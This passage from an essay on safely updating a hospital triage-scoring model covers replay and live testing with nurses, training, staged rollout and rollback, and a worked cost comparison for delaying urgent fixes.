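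The score logs also don't capture corrections that staff make by changing the input. A nurse might enter "severe pain" instead of "moderate pain" to raise a low score, and the displayed and final scores would then match.

#### Replay old records, then watch nurses work

Next, the developer runs last year's records through both versions, much as Jahani and colleagues ran old prompts on a new image generator. Because the records include what nurses actually entered, the replay also covers corrections like "severe pain". The developer should then add each nurse's usual adjustment to the new score. The patient who should score 50 then gets 70, a problem the developer would mistake for an improvement if it tested only the software.

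Replay can't show how soon nurses would notice the change. Recorded outcomes can also be misleading. If doctors treated a high-risk patient quickly and she recovered, her record may make the old version's high score look wrong.

The hospital therefore needs a live test on simulated patients, in which experienced nurses and newcomers each use both versions. The FAA's use of experienced pilots is a good precedent for including experienced nurses, and Bansal and colleagues' experiment shows why including them matters. The developer could also tell only half of the experienced nurses about the change to see whether the announcement works, though this suggestion rests on judgement.

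The test needs many cases because serious errors are rare. If nurses handle n patients without a serious error, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/n. Ruling out a rate above 1% for patients with abdominal pain, at that confidence, would take about 300 such patients with no serious error. The FAA's criteria for choosing flight scenarios can help the developer decide which cases to focus on: how likely a failure is, how bad the consequences would be and how soon the pilot would discover it.

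#### Preserve the old behaviour or make the change unmistakable

The two changes need different treatment. For abdominal pain, the old behaviour was right, so the developer should preserve it. If retraining doesn't work, the hospital could keep using the old version's scores for these patients. Sheng and Lu's tests only partly support this fallback, because falling back on the old model lowered overall accuracy in one test.

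Preserving the old behaviour for beta blockers would mean keeping the fault. The developer should make the correction hard to miss, for example by showing "beta blockers already included" next to the score. If a nurse still adds points, the software could require a reason before accepting them. Besnard and Cacitti's small steelworks study supports interrupting an old action this way.

Replacing all the scores with colours would also break the habit of adding 20. But if 100 of the 1,000 weekly patients take beta blockers, nurses would have to learn colours in place of the familiar scores for the 900 who don't. Limiting the visible change to the affected patients seems better, though this is also a judgement.

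#### Announce the change and let nurses practise

Under the FAA's standard for Level A, a notice alone would not be enough, because the change could cause harm if a nurse forgot it. Hospitals don't have to follow that standard, and applying it here is a judgement, but it gives the developer a clear test of when to do more than send a notice.

The announcement should name the patients affected and the action to take, such as "Stop adding points for beta blockers." Rismani and colleagues' writing experiment suggests that a general explanation may not help, but the Iowa driving studies offer more support for educating users about complicated updates.

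Practice on old cases would speed up relearning. A nurse who assesses 30 patients a shift will see about three who take beta blockers, so she would need five shifts to see 15, and she might not find out how most of them fared. In a half-hour session, she could work through 15 old cases and see the right answer after each one. Fifteen is only a guess, so the session should be the shortest that the live test shows to be effective.

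Solomon and colleagues' demonstrations support choosing cases from the changed group, although their participants compared versions rather than practising a new response. The session should also include patients whose scores have not changed. If every exercise teaches nurses to leave the score alone, they may stop making corrections that patients still need. The FAA similarly requires that simplified training devices not teach pilots the wrong thing.

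#### Release in stages and keep the old version ready

The hospital group could update one department at a time, in random order. Everyone in a department should use the same version, and nurses who work in two departments should get the update in both on the same day. The steelworks accident and Sarter and Woods's survey show the danger of switching between similar versions.

If the update goes badly, the hospital can restore the old version, a step that worked quickly for Ganguly and Carmena's monkeys. But restoring it becomes riskier as nurses adapt to the new version. If nurses now add c points on average for patients on beta blockers, these patients' scores are c points too high with the new version and would be 20 − c points too low with the old one.

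The two errors are equally large when c is 10. A score that is too low can leave a seriously ill patient waiting, which is usually worse than seeing a less ill patient too soon. The hospital should therefore stop treating the old version as a safe fallback while nurses still add more than 10 points. After that, going back is another update and needs its own warning. The calculation covers only beta blockers, so the hospital might still go back if errors in the new version for other patients proved far more dangerous.

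#### Watch results by time since the update

The hospital should count the time from each nurse's first shift with the new version, not from the release date, because a nurse who returns from leave in the fourth week will only then start using it.

The average correction for beta blockers is a useful early measure because the software records it immediately. If it falls from 20 points towards zero, nurses are relearning. But an average of 10 could mean that every nurse has halved her correction, or that half have stopped correcting and the rest still add 20. Biswas and colleagues' reanalysis makes the second pattern plausible, so the hospital should check each nurse's corrections and offer more practice to those who haven't changed.

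Serious deterioration among patients in the waiting room is rarer and takes longer to measure, but it matters more. If its rate rises among experienced nurses' patients and then falls, the likely cause is habits from the old version. If it stays high for newcomers' patients too, the new version is probably the cause. A satisfaction survey can't replace these measures, as Wang and Yin's experiments showed.

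### When a fix can't wait

The main objection to this procedure is that patients remain exposed to the old fault while the developer prepares. A four-week test might prevent some confusion after the release but allow more harm before it.

Rushed changes also do harm. Human Factors 101 reports that about a third of the incidents that the US Chemical Safety Board investigated between 1998 and 2015 involved problems in managing technical changes. That figure includes changes to equipment and materials, so it gives little indication of how often old habits were to blame. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much harm the old fault causes in the meantime.

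To compare the two risks, let D be the delay in weeks and R the length of the relearning period. Let o be the number of serious triage errors per week with the old version, and n the number with the new version after relearning. During relearning, there are b errors per week without preparation and p with it. Preparation prevents R(b − p) errors, and waiting causes D(o − n), so the delay is worthwhile only if

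R(b − p) > D(o − n).

Suppose the old version leads to 3 serious errors a week and the new one to 2 once nurses have adjusted. Relearning takes two weeks, with 7 errors a week without preparation and 4 with it. Delaying the update by four weeks to prepare then prevents 2 × 3 = 6 errors during relearning, but causes 4 × 1 = 4 because the old version stays in use longer. A delay of more than six weeks would cause more errors than it prevented.

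Without preparation, the hospital would have 8 extra errors during relearning and then avoid one error per week, so it would take eight weeks to offset the extra errors, compared with two weeks with preparation.

If the old fault causes 12 errors a week instead of 3, waiting four weeks causes 40 errors to prevent 6, and any delay longer than about four days does more harm than good. Even with confused nurses, errors fall from 12 to 7 in the first week after the update, so there is no initial increase to make up for.

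The developer needs to count the harm that remains after people compensate. A fault that looks alarming in a test of the software may cause few errors if every nurse corrects for it, but temporary staff may not know about it. Suppose the old version would lead to 12 errors a week if temporary staff saw every patient, and 3 if experienced nurses did. If temporary staff see a quarter of the patients, the total is 5.25 errors a week. If they also have nothing to relearn, preparation prevents only 4.5 errors, while each week of waiting causes 3.25, so the longest worthwhile delay falls from six weeks to about ten days.

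The numbers are invented, and a real developer would have only rough estimates. The calculation still shows which facts to look for. It also shows that a department with many new or temporary staff should usually release a correction sooner.

An urgent security fix often doesn't need to change what users see. A developer can keep it separate from changes to the model and replay old records to confirm that the scores are identical. Security staff can then release the patch immediately, without asking nurses to relearn anything. If the developer bundles the fix with a retrained model to save time, the hospital has to accept both or stay vulnerable.

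Some urgent safety fixes change how a system behaves but leave users' old habits harmless, as Tesla's update to the Model 3's brakes did. A developer can release such a fix at once. The triage update is different, because a nurse who keeps adding 20 points can delay another patient's care.

Even then, the developer can attach the "beta blockers already included" label on the first day and send nurses a one-sentence warning. Practice and closer monitoring can follow within the week. If the developer has found the fault but not finished the correction, the software could stop showing scores for patients on beta blockers. Nurses would then have to assess about 100 people a week without its help, which is a real burden in a busy department, but they could not add 20 to a score they don't see.
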